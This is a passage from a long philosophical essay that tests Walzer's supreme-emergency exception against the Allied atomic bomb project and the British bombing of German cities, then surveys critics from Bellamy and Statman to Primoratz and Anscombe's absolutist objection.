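Sabotage was more promising. German physicists wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for a reactor. A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb. Their main source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked its heavy-water cells without killing anyone. The Germans repaired the plant, and that November an American bombing raid on it killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water across a lake on its way to Germany. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegian civilians.

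These deaths need a justification, but it doesn't have to be supreme emergency. The saboteurs wanted to sink the barrels and would have preferred an empty ferry, so the principle of double effect could permit the attack if stopping the shipment was important enough. The raid and the sinking together killed fewer than fifty people. If attacks of this kind could have kept Hitler from getting a bomb, the claim that the Allies had no other means would be false.

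They could not have been sure of that. Heavy water mattered only for the reactor route, so sinking it would not have stopped a plant that separated uranium, the method Frisch and Peierls had described. Saboteurs also have to know where the plants are, and in 1940, when the British decided to investigate, they knew of no German bomb factory to attack.

Intelligence was a cheaper alternative, and the Allies could have done more with it. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018) reports that Germany's heavy water was going to scattered laboratories, at least one of them purely academic. By the summer of 1942 the British had inferred from this that German work was still experimental, but they did not tell the Americans. The article goes too far in suggesting that sharing this might have spared Washington the race, because American work was also still experimental that summer,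 and the United States had a bomb three years later. Evidence that a rival is still in the laboratory is reassuring for a year or two at most. But it was a reason to keep looking, and Groves did not appoint a group to study the German programme until late 1943.

### Could a counter-threat have worked?

Rotblat joined because he believed that Hitler would use a bomb if he had one, that nothing could protect people against it, and that only fear of retaliation in kind would deter him. He concluded that the Allies needed a bomb so that nobody would use one. He says he never imagined dropping it, even on the Germans.

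Forty years later he called this folly. He wrote that deterrence would not have worked on "a psychopath like Hitler", whose last order from the Berlin bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany in return. This is plausible for April 1945, when Hitler had nothing left to protect, but less convincing for 1943, when he still hoped to win. Germany had large stocks of nerve agents throughout the later years of the war but did not use them on British cities, and fear of retaliation is one common explanation.

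Timing was a more serious problem for deterrence. On Compton's estimate, Germany would have had the bomb a year before the United States, so an American counter-threat might have prevented later attacks but not the first ones. Secrecy was also a problem, since Hitler could not fear a weapon he did not know about. The Allies would have had to tell him at some point, and the people who ran the project made no known plan to do so.

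The bomb would have been more effective if the Allies had been willing to drop it. Walzer cites C. P. Snow's novel *The New Men*, in which some atomic scientists refuse absolutely to use the bomb on people, but most give "a conditional no" and would drop it only if there were no other way of saving the war against Hitler. Walzer says he has been defending this conditional view. On this view, the bomb could have been worth having even if it deterred nobody. But someone who holds it can no longer say, as Rotblat did, that the bomb was only for preventing its own use. They have accepted that they might destroy a German city, so they need the full exemption.

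The people who worked on the Allied bomb from 1940 to 1943 had some reason to expect that it would reduce the danger from a German one. They could claim little more than that a late and imperfect reply to a German bomb was better than none.

### When the danger receded

Evidence against a German bomb had been building before November 1944. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not on course to produce one. The British had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who was an adviser to a scientific publisher. They could also easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. They shared their conclusion with the Americans.

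In January 1944 Groves agreed with the British that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat that as final until someone had explained away the reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

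The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of intelligence officers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In late November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, studied papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems not to have been convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

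Explanations differ for Germany's failure to build a bomb. Rotblat attributed it to wrong calculations and faulty experiments. Heisenberg gave a more flattering explanation. *War on Heisenberg*, in the London Review of Books, reports that he told its writer in 1947 that he had never wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Even if this was true, the Allies had no way to know it during the war.

Groves had a reasonable point, because failing to see a bomb factory is weak evidence that there isn't one. But Walzer puts the burden of proof on the leader, who must show that the danger is real before doing something forbidden. Groves reversed this by refusing to stop until the danger was disproved, and with a catastrophe as bad as a Nazi bomb, someone can always think of one more possibility to rule out. For officials who had seen the British reports, the emergency was doubtful from the end of 1943.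 After Strasbourg they could not reasonably claim there was one, except perhaps for a few months while they checked.

Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would not succeed in building an atomic bomb, he "would never have lifted a finger". His regret about how things turned out doesn't imply that he should have acted differently in August 1939. He could not have known the outcome, and he had asked only for research.

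### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, early in 1944. He saw that the Americans were still far from finished despite all their money and equipment, so Germany could hardly be about to succeed. This undermined his reason for coming, but he stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. In March, he says, he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Late in the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," Rotblat wrote. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

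Rotblat's essay is uncertain evidence of his motives in 1944. Security officers suspected him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He says he showed that their file was worthless, but they still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife. Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" that Rotblat published, "but no less noble". According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), some of Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of that account. The essay's argument doesn't depend on his motives, though. If the only good reason to build the bomb was the prospect of a German one, that reason had gone.

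Rotblat asked other scientists why they didn't draw the same conclusion. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right and wanted to wait for the test before debating the bomb's use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said many years later that it had not occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was beaten.

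None of these is a supreme emergency. Saving American soldiers is the most serious of the four reasons, but on Walzer's account a quicker victory, or one that loses fewer soldiers, can't justify attacking civilians. Rotblat thought the war had damaged people's judgment. He cites a letter of May 1943 in which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, discussed with Enrico Fermi the idea of poisoning food with radioactive strontium. Oppenheimer advised against trying it unless they could kill half a million people. Rotblat presumed that they dropped the idea only because it was technically impossible. He did not exempt himself. He was not an absolute pacifist, and he could not promise to behave differently in the same situation.

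### Trying to limit the bomb's use

By the summer of 1945 some of the Chicago scientists were trying to control what the government did with the bomb. In the Franck Report, a committee under the physicist James Franck argued, mostly on practical grounds, against dropping it on Japan without warning. Hook notes that the committee, whose most influential member was Leo Szilard, was more concerned with getting international control of atomic energy than with the morality of the attack. The committee did warn that a surprise attack might make the United States lose the world's confidence and set off "a wave of horror and repulsion".

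In July Szilard went further and petitioned the president. He and the other signatories said that they had once had to fear a German atomic attack, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard detailed terms and refused to surrender. Seventy Chicago scientists endorsed the petition, according to ZNetwork's *80 Years After Trinity*. Szilard also tried to circulate it at Los Alamos, which by then mattered far more than Chicago.

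The scientists disagreed about using the bomb. *The Ongoing Story of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (American Scientist, 2018), a teaching dialogue by a physicist, describes a poll at the Chicago laboratory in which almost half wanted a military demonstration in Japan and some wanted direct use. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who advised the government's Interim Committee on atomic policy, could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. A dud would have been embarrassing, and there was very little material to spare.

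The government went ahead anyway. Walzer had observed that the scientists had no political power and could not control how their work was used once it was done. This matters for the test of whether people will stop when the danger recedes. Szilard tried to stop, but others could continue the work he had helped to start.

### Planning for Japan in 1943

The people who could have stopped the bomb may never have seen it mainly as an answer to Germany. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb. The general view, in Groves's summary, was that the best target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode, it would sink in deep water, and the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

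Makhijani asked some of the surviving scientists about the 1943 discussion. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was "amazed". Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered thinking in 1944 that Germany would be the target. Makhijani found no plans for using the bomb on Germany. He also notes that the project chose the American B-29, which the air force never meant for Europe, to carry the bomb, although a modified British Lancaster could have carried it there.

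"Always" is an exaggeration. The discussion of Truk was a brief part of a long meeting, two years before there was a bomb, and the first detailed work on targets came in the spring of 1945. Roosevelt still regarded Germany as a possible target. During the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944, he told Groves and Stimson that he was willing to use the bomb there, as Groves disclosed years later in Time's *Historical Notes*. Groves said he had explained why it would be difficult. Truk was also a naval base, and an attack on the fleet there need not have broken the rule against aiming at civilians.

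The evidence still damages the official case. A bomb meant to deter Hitler has to be able to reach Germany, and nobody seems to have given much thought to getting it there. The officials also knew that the purpose mattered. Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. But the committee chose Truk because it did not want German physicists to get hold of a dud, which suggests that the fear of Germany was genuine.

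The scientists are easier to defend. Groves kept them out of discussions of targets, so they had good reason to keep believing that they were working against Hitler. Their ignorance partly excuses them, but it also left them relying on the honesty of people who told them very little, and unable to study the case, which Walzer requires of anyone who claims an emergency.

By 1944 there were other reasons to finish the bomb. Congress wanted to know where the money was going, and Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. James Byrnes gave Roosevelt a similar warning in March 1945. In *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, Makhijani (2025) says the project sped up in December 1944, just when it was clear that Germany had no viable bomb programme.

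### How long the excuse lasted

For physicists in Birmingham or Liverpool in 1940, the case for calling it an emergency was strong. Germany had excellent physicists and was conquering Europe. They had calculated that a bomb was possible, there was no defence against it, and anyone who waited for proof would be too late. Even Makhijani, who thinks the Americans took a terrible wrong turn, says the fear in 1939 "was legitimate". It is hard to say what else the physicists should have believed.

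On the other hand, Germany was never close to completing a bomb, and nobody had direct evidence that it was. Compton inferred the danger from what his own side could do. By the time the United States began production, the Allies had other ways of winning the war, and the counter-threat might have come too late to stop the first attacks. The US government finished the bomb after the danger had gone and used it on a country that had no bomb.

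| Test | 1940–41: research | Mid-1942 to 1943: production | After November 1944: completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of aggression | Britain, yes; the United States only from December 1941 | Yes | Yes |
| Monstrous outcome | Yes | Yes, if Germany got the bomb first | No |
| Close danger | Only if the last chance to start counts | The same, with fear at its height | No |
| No other means | No reliable ones | Doubtful | No: the Allies were winning |
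| Likely to reduce the danger | Somewhat | Somewhat | There was no German bomb to deter |
| Danger made by someone else | Yes | Yes | No: the only bomb was American |
| Careful study | Good on the physics, poor on Germany | Poor on Germany | The findings made no difference |
| Willing to stop | Too early to say | Too early to say | One scientist was; the government was not |

On Walzer's own terms, the prospect of a Nazi atomic bomb was not a supreme emergency, because all eight tests must be met and the danger was never close in the ordinary sense. If facing the last chance to respond can count as closeness, the danger justified starting research in 1940 and, with more doubt, starting production in 1942. This justification was weak for well-informed officials by the end of 1943, but it lasted until late 1944 for scientists who knew only what Groves allowed them to know. It never extended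 to dropping the bomb on a city, because Germany never had a bomb that such an attack could have stopped.

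## Does the exception survive its critics?

The verdict that the Nazi bomb was not a supreme emergency depends on Walzer's tests, and many philosophers reject the doctrine behind them. If these critics are right, it would have been wrong for the Allies to destroy a German city, however close and terrible the danger was.

### Rights and consequences

Bellamy, a scholar of international relations, thinks the exception contradicts the rest of Walzer's theory. Walzer bases noncombatant immunity on rights. He writes that we should regard life and liberty as "something like absolute values", and that a person can lose these rights only through his own acts. In a supreme emergency, though, German civilians lose their protection because of what Hitler has done. Bellamy concludes that on Walzer's view their rights were conditional from the start. He thinks Walzer has fallen back on utilitarianism,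 the form of consequentialism in which the right act is the one that produces the greatest overall welfare. Walzer invites this charge by calling his position "the utilitarianism of extremity".

Orend similarly objects that Walzer can't consistently combine a calculation of results with guilt. Walzer says that a leader in an emergency does wrong by doing what he ought to do, but a utilitarian sees no paradox, because she picks the option with the best results and has nothing to feel guilty about.

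Primoratz replies to Orend in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, and much of his reply also works against Bellamy's charge. Every plausible theory of war takes account of consequences, and just war theory itself includes tests of proportion and the prospect of success. Utilitarians go further and claim that nothing else counts, which Walzer denies. Primoratz thinks Walzer should have spoken of consequences rather than utilitarianism. He also thinks most of the paradox disappears once we distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a true dilemma, both courses are equally wrong and nothing settles which to take. In an ordinary moral conflict, one course is worse, so we should take the other and regret the harm it does. Primoratz says supreme emergency is a very grave conflict of the ordinary kind.

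Walzer and a utilitarian can also reach different verdicts. A utilitarian who believed Harris's claim that wrecking cities would save lives overall would have had to approve of the raids of 1943 and 1944, but Walzer condemns them even if Harris was right. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer along similar lines. He calls the exception "tightly cabined" and thinks it fits Walzer's pluralism, which is roughly the view that morality contains several basic values and no master principle for ranking them. Lund also appeals to Walzer's doubts that abstract philosophy can answer urgent political questions. Those doubts may explain why Walzer has no formula, but they are no reason to think the bombing was right.

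Bellamy has a better point when he compares Walzer with the realists, who hold that states should do whatever their survival requires. Most realists think a prudent state will obey the laws of war in ordinary times, because it wants allies and fears retaliation, and will break them when it must. Walzer thinks the rule still binds a leader who breaks it. Bellamy accepts that this difference is real in theory but doubts that it matters in practice. It may not matter during an emergency, because a leader who feels guilty drops the same bombs as one who doesn't. It should matter afterwards, when Walzer's leader has to stop the bombing and admit that it was wrong, though Churchill did neither.

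### The small country and the large one

Bellamy thinks the exception is too utilitarian, but the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman makes almost the opposite objection, arguing that no weighing of harms could justify it. In *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Benbaji (2010) sets out Statman's argument and tries to answer it.

Suppose a huge aggressor is about to exterminate a small, decent country and threatens nobody else. The country can save itself only with weapons that will kill more innocent people than it has inhabitants. Most people who accept the exception would let the country use them. This can't be justified as the lesser evil, because the weapons would kill more innocent people than they saved. According to Benbaji, threshold deontology can't justify it either, because whether the threshold has been passed depends on the same measure of disaster.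 The exception therefore seems simply to let a community prefer its own people.

Self-defence would explain the preference. A woman may kill ten murderers if that is the only way to stop them from killing her, even though more people die than are saved. It would also explain why the exception doesn't seem to cover natural disasters. If an asteroid were heading for New York, the United States could not justifiably divert it to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers, because the Libyans are not attacking anyone. The International Court of Justice used the language of self-defence in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it said it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them if its survival was at stake.

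But Statman thinks the right of self-defence applies only against people who bear some responsibility for the threat. A street cleaner or a small child in Hamburg bears none, and their nationality doesn't make them attackers. So self-defence can't justify killing them either, and Statman concludes that the exception has no moral basis.

Benbaji replies that the killer's attitude to his victims matters as well as the number of deaths. He calls a killing dehumanising if the killer believes his victim has no moral worth and kills because he thinks it promotes the good. The Nazis murdered the Jews in this way. Benbaji argues that such a murder is worse than an ordinary one, much as the law treats intentional killing as worse than reckless killing. A leader might therefore be right to prevent dehumanising murders even by killing a larger number of innocent people whose humanity he does not deny.

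Benbaji's argument captures the common feeling that a death toll leaves out part of what was wrong with Nazism. But it makes a people's right to defend itself depend on what its murderers believe. If an army exterminated a people for their oil, without believing them less than human, the victims would lose just as much, yet under this argument they would have less licence to resist.

A simpler reply is to give up the intuition about the small country. Perhaps it should not kill more innocent people than it would save, terrible as that is. Walzer would object, because he doubts that large nations have greater rights than small ones. But he could still defend his main example, since a lasting Nazi victory would probably have killed many times more people than the British bombing did. Statman's case is therefore strong against an exception that ignores numbers, but weaker against one that applies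 only when the disaster is vastly greater than the crime.

Statman's remaining point is that the child is not responsible for the threat, so killing her can't be justified as self-defence. A defender of the exception therefore has to say that the scale of the disaster overrides her right to life. Threshold deontologists and absolutists disagree mainly about whether anything can override that right, and Statman's argument does not settle the question.

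### A nation and a person

Walzer admits that he can't fully explain why a nation may do what a person in mortal danger may not, but he understates the problem. If no Londoner may kill a German child to save her own life, it is hard to see how millions of Londoners could authorise the prime minister to do it for them.

One answer appeals to the prime minister's official duties. Bellamy quotes the philosopher Sidney Axinn, who thinks we have "an inept leader" if he is too fastidious to break the law when nothing else will succeed. This is a fair complaint about a leader who cares mainly about his own innocence. But an office usually requires its holder to pursue other people's interests by permissible means. For example, a lawyer may not bribe the judge, even to help her client.

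Primoratz offers two other reasons. Killing a whole people differs in scale from a single murder. A people also gives its members the framework for almost everything they do, including a past they remember and a future they hope for, so its destruction is a greater loss than the sum of the deaths. Walzer had made a similar point by quoting Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who described political society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn.

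These are good reasons to think the destruction of a people is exceptionally bad, but they don't give the British a reason to care more about Britain, because a Swede or a Brazilian could recognise the same loss. If the exception rests on them, it permits a government to act for another people as readily as for its own, so Britain could have claimed it on behalf of the Poles. The exception would then no longer be limited to self-preservation, and the objection about partiality would lose most of its force.

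Critics also question exactly what has to be at stake. Waldron asks whether Walzer means the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation. Primoratz finds four different answers in Walzer's writings: a threat to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, the same fate for one people, and the loss of a political community's "survival and freedom". He rejects the first as unintelligible, because even in the Nazi and Soviet camps both prisoners and guards went on making moral judgments. He also rejects the last if it means only that a state will lose its independence. That loss is often serious, but many conquered countries have recovered from it, and it could hardly justify massacring someone else's children.

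### Who else may claim it?

Walzer wrote about states, and his critics soon asked why other groups couldn't use the same argument. He condemns terrorism without exception, yet he defends the British raids before 1942. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, points out that those raids fit Walzer's own definition of terrorism, the random killing of civilians for a political purpose.

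Walzer's essay on terrorism gives two reasons why groups fighting a state can never justify it. In a liberal democracy they have other ways to press their grievances, and against a totalitarian state terrorism can't succeed. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady noticed that Britain's bombing of Germany was itself terror against a totalitarian state. Either such terror can't work, and the bombing was pointless, or it can, and Walzer has lost his argument against resistance movements that use it.

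Coady thinks that once stateless peoples can claim the exception, it becomes difficult to deny it to anyone. He asks why it shouldn't also be open to a huge corporation that many people depend on for their livelihoods, or to an individual in a truly desperate situation. Every extension takes away some of the "rarity value" that made the exception believable. He would rather have no exception than a wide one.

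In a later reprint of the essay, Walzer allowed that a group without a state might be justified in using terrorism to prevent genocide, though he added that no recent terrorist campaign had faced such a threat. Primoratz thinks this is the right direction. A stateless people and those who fight for it should have the same claim as a recognised state, but a corporation facing bankruptcy shouldn't, because nobody faces extermination. The exception stays rare because of the kind of disaster it requires, and a government has no more right to it than a rebel army. Coady's objection therefore refutes Walzer's preference for states but not the exception itself.

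Whether the side in the wrong can invoke the exception is a harder question. Waldron considers whether the exception has to be neutral, so that "our enemies" could use it too. Bellamy cites the Serbs in the 1990s, who had reason from their own point of view to fear that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would bring massacre and expulsion. He calls this belief misplaced and doesn't find their appeal to the exception plausible, but he says they could make it under Walzer's doctrine.

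The tests rule out most such claims. A sincere fear is not enough, and a government that is itself driving people from their homes can usually reduce the danger by stopping. But an aggressor might be losing and offering to surrender while its former victims are determined to exterminate its whole population in revenge. It would not qualify for the exception, because under the first test the community must be the victim of aggression. Yet its children did not start the war, and they stand to lose as much as any other children. Walzer himself insists that the rules of fighting are the same for both sides. If the point of the exception is to prevent the destruction of a people, it should cover this people too, and the first test is too strict. Readers who find this intolerable may have accepted the exception only because they imagined their own side using it.

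### Twenty years of air doctrine

Walzer asks his readers to imagine that they must either bomb German cities or greatly increase Hitler's chance of winning. Bellamy calls this a false choice. Britain had considerable help in 1940 from Australia, Canada, India and other parts of the Commonwealth. If its leaders saw few alternatives to bombing cities, that was because the Royal Air Force had been preparing to attack civilian morale for more than twenty years.

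In 1918 Frederick Sykes, the chief of the air staff, recommended raids on crowded industrial districts to spread alarm and break the workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the RAF, complained after the First World War that only a shortage of resources had stopped him from destroying Germany's industrial centres. A few years later he said the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army and the air force's was to defeat "the enemy nation". When the Second World War came, he argued that the air force's job was not to give close support to British troops in Belgium. Yet he admitted he wasn't sure strategic bombing would work.

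Another British officer, John Slessor, had argued in lectures to the Army Staff College between 1931 and 1934 that aircraft should instead cut off the enemy's forces in the field by attacking their supply lines, transport and headquarters. The Americans used this method to great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy thinks that if Slessor rather than Trenchard had dominated the RAF, the government would have had a much wider choice in 1940.

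He also doubts that bombing cities helped against the immediate danger. Germany could not invade because the Luftwaffe failed to win control of the air over Britain. If an invading army had landed, burning houses in Hamburg would not have weakened it. Bellamy adds that German production in July 1944 was more than three times its level in February 1942. Production might have grown even faster without the bombing, but the figure doesn't suggest that the raids were crippling Germany.

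Bellamy's alternative was not readily available in 1940, though. Slessor's method worked best with an army to support, and after the fall of France Britain had no army on the Continent. It also needed crews who could hit a bridge or a railway junction, which the British crews of 1941 could not reliably do. The bombers could still usefully attack some military targets, such as the invasion barges Germany had gathered in the Channel ports. But a government can't replace its air force in the middle of a crisis, so Churchill had to decide what to do with the one he had.

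If Bellamy is right that bad decisions in the 1920s left Britain with bad options in 1940, the people who made those decisions deserve blame. But a child in Coventry had no part in them, and a Nazi victory would have endangered her just as much. So the history doesn't cancel the emergency, for the same reason that foolish diplomacy doesn't cancel one when the government can no longer call the enemy off.

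Officers who had spent their careers preparing to bomb cities were likely to report that nothing else would work, which makes their advice less trustworthy. Walzer's leader has to allow for that when he takes the best advice he can get. A government that expects a murderous enemy also has a duty to develop lawful ways to fight him while it has time. If it prepares only the forbidden method and then pleads that it has no other, its leaders are guilty of failing to prepare as well as of the bombing.

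### Aiming at something else

Bellamy believes a country can meet a supreme emergency without ever aiming at civilians. He would instead relax the rule about side effects. Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, although their bombs would kill more people on the ground, and commanders could send more aircraft to make up for the poor aim. Soldiers unsure whether a person was a combatant could assume so. In a supreme emergency, Bellamy says, proportionality would allow "almost any degree of collateral damage" from an attack on an important enough military target. It might allow small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. It would still rule out fire-bombing a city centre or using weapons of mass destruction on populated areas.

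Bellamy's rule keeps the prohibition intact, but it may not save many people. Throughout the war the British government told the public that its bombers were aiming at German industry, and in 1943 Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, argued that the whole of an industrial city was itself a military target. A government that wanted to misuse the rule could say the same. Bellamy concedes that he can't prove fewer civilians would die under it, but he thinks this is likely because the rule would forbid some of the most reckless bombing and might prevent a cycle of revenge.

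Neu points to the same weakness in *The supreme emergency of war*, arguing that leaders who have moral reasons to act in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths. He thinks Walzer is wrong to reserve the idea, and the dirty hands that go with it, for intentional killing in a struggle for survival. Someone who accepts double effect will answer that intention makes a moral difference. But if a commander may kill almost any number of bystanders so long as he is aiming at something else, that difference has to justify killing on an enormous scale. Bellamy's proposal is a good reason to look harder for military targets, but it is less convincing as proof that a desperate country can always avoid the choice Walzer describes.

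### Everyone's emergency

People at war nearly always think their danger is supreme. Nathanson argues that Walzer makes this mistake easy by describing the danger in two ways. Walzer speaks of a threat to "everything decent in our lives" when he writes about the Nazis, and elsewhere of the enslavement or extermination of a people.

Almost anyone can claim that the broad description of a supreme emergency fits their situation. Nathanson observes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans felt that their civilisation was in danger and any means of preventing more attacks would be justified. Supporters of Osama bin Laden probably felt much the same about the threat from the United States. People who have lived for years under a brutal government may also see their situation as a supreme emergency, and Nathanson isn't sure Walzer could show them why they are wrong. The narrow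 description is much clearer, but Nathanson doubts that it fits Britain, whose people did not face extermination. He also expects people facing lesser disasters to ignore it. He concludes that we should treat civilian immunity as absolute.

The best evidence for his fear is Britain's failure to stop bombing cities once the emergency had passed. One example can't establish a general rule, and the British government never openly claimed a right to kill civilians. Still, if a democracy with a free press could not stop in time, it would be rash to expect better of other governments.

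Primoratz replies that people can misunderstand or abuse any moral rule, and that slippery-slope warnings grow weaker as the harm from obeying the rule increases. He imagines telling a people on the edge of extermination that they must not use the only means that might save them, because others would later abuse the precedent. Although the risk of abuse would be a poor reason to give people who are about to die, it would be a good reason for everyone else to be suspicious of anyone who claims to be in their position, and to keep the exception out of military manuals.

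In *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012), Statman gives a slippery-slope argument that doesn't depend on bad faith or panic. He starts from the fact that emergencies differ by degree. If a community may kill thousands of noncombatants to prevent its own massacre, it seems that it may kill several hundred to prevent a less murderous campaign, and so on down to the ordinary dangers of war, until nothing remains of noncombatant immunity.

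The solution he finds most attractive, though he is not sure it will work, treats the rules of war as a kind of contract. Parties to a contract may choose a sharp line because soldiers need one they can follow, even if the wrongs on either side of it differ only slightly. Benbaji's *Contractarianism and Emergency* develops the idea further. Many civilians, such as rulers, activists and enthusiastic supporters, may share the blame for an unjust war. States have agreed not to attack even these people, in return for safety for their own civilians, and in extreme circumstances the agreement collapses. This could explain why a Nazi official loses his protection, but it does much less to explain why an infant should lose hers, since she was innocent before any agreement was made.

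### Excusing the act or shrinking the exception

Orend tries to keep what is persuasive in Walzer's view without saying that killing civilians is ever right. He thinks absolutism is unrealistic, because no government will accept the massacre of its people, and irresponsible, because protecting them is its first duty. But he also sees a supreme emergency as a moral tragedy in which every option is a serious wrong. He thinks a country in that position will do whatever it takes to survive, and that we may excuse it because it acts under extreme duress.

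He compares it to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. We first think the man is a coward. On reflection, we may see that he was so frightened that he hardly chose at all, and we may decide not to punish him, although what he did was wrong.

The comparison suits a terrified soldier better than a government. As Primoratz points out, political and military committees decide whether to bomb cities, usually with time to discuss the alternatives, and a member overcome by fear would have to leave. The records of British decision-making show that the people involved were calculating. This kind of excuse also can't guide someone deciding what to do, because it applies only to people who are no longer able to ask that question. It would be an even stranger defence of scientists and officials who spend years building a weapon.

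Primoratz prefers to keep a justification but make it much harder to obtain. He replaces supreme emergency with "moral disaster", which covers only the extermination of a people and its expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement because the word can mean anything from ancient slavery to life under a Soviet-backed government, and because enslaved people can hope for freedom. He includes expulsion because a people that has lost its homeland may be unable to continue its way of life even if most of its members survive. It is odd, as he says, that Walzer never mentions this.

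This list is clearer than Walzer's but still disputable. Slavery for several generations can destroy a way of life as thoroughly as exile can, and some exiled peoples have survived for centuries. If the test is whether a people can continue, there is a strong case for adding the worst kinds of enslavement to the list.

Primoratz makes a bigger change to the standard of evidence. Walzer lets a leader wager on bombing if he has studied the matter carefully and sees no reasonable alternative. Primoratz answers that this takes the danger seriously but gives too little weight to the killing. He says a leader must have very strong reasons to believe both that the attack will work and that nothing else will. Without those reasons, the leader must not attack, even in a desperate situation.

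This requirement seems reasonable, since the victims are certain to die and the benefit is a guess. Britain in 1940 would have failed it badly. Its leaders had little evidence that bombing could defeat Germany, and by 1941 they knew how inaccurate it was. Primoratz thinks no argument can justify the campaign, which he calls an "utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity". He therefore accepts Walzer's idea of an exception but denies that the bombing, the case that made the idea famous, qualifies.

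The strict standard may rule out killing civilians even in a real emergency, because leaders then have little time and poor information, and may almost never have very strong reasons to think that the killing will save their people. Primoratz says that his view makes such killing "almost absolutely wrong", but in practice the exception may never apply. He would probably not mind, but a people whose only chance of escaping extermination was a gamble with poor odds would have to accept its fate.

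### What would defeat the doctrine

Bellamy's charge of inconsistency fails, because a right can be very strong without being absolute. The objections about partiality, symmetry and misuse are stronger, but a narrower or more even-handed exception survives each of them. The history of British air doctrine counts against Britain's use of the exception and gives other governments a reason to prepare better options.

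The doctrine would fail if killing civilians never averted a disaster, because the exception would then never apply. Bellamy comes close to claiming this when he says it is difficult to recall a single case in which killing noncombatants has won a war. The obvious reply is that Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians dispute how much the bombs and the Soviet attack each contributed to the surrender. His claim is therefore plausible for the bombers of 1940 but much less secure for atomic weapons.

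The exception would also fail if no disaster, however large, could override the rights of someone who bears no responsibility for it. None of these critics has proved that. Until someone does, the most defensible exception is roughly the one Primoratz describes. Any people facing extermination or expulsion could invoke it, but only with strong evidence that nothing else would work. It would not have allowed Britain to bomb Hamburg in 1940, or the Allies to drop an atomic bomb on Berlin on the basis of Compton's assumption that German physicists were keeping up with his own.

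## Why do absolutists say that no stakes could justify it?

Absolutists hold that nobody may deliberately kill an innocent person, however many others die because of the refusal. Elizabeth Anscombe defended this view in 1956, when Oxford University proposed to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She spoke against it because Truman had ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She lost badly, and only three or four colleagues joined her, according to Oxford University Press' *G.E.M. Anscombe on the evil of demanding unconditional surrender in war*.

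### Killing as a means

Anscombe (1956) then set out her reasons in a privately printed pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree*, where she wrote that "choosing to kill the innocent as a means to your ends is always murder". She meant each term strictly, and by "innocent" she meant "not harming". A soldier asleep in his camp is still harming, because of his role in the war, but he becomes innocent when he surrenders. A farmer is innocent even if the army may eat his wheat.

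The words "as a means" make the rule depend on intention, so Anscombe, like other defenders of double effect, doesn't count every foreseen civilian death as murder, though she adds that unscrupulousness about the risk can make it murder. Truman couldn't claim that the deaths in Hiroshima were merely foreseen, because he used them to make Japan surrender. The army headquarters in the city wouldn't help his defence either. Anscombe says that an attacker who can destroy his target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people can't very well claim that they died by accident.

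People also can't choose what they intend by describing their action differently. Michon's *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* gives the example of someone who claims that Truman meant only to put ink on a sheet of paper and hand it to a subordinate. But Truman signed the order so that the bombs would fall on the cities, and that was part of what he intended.

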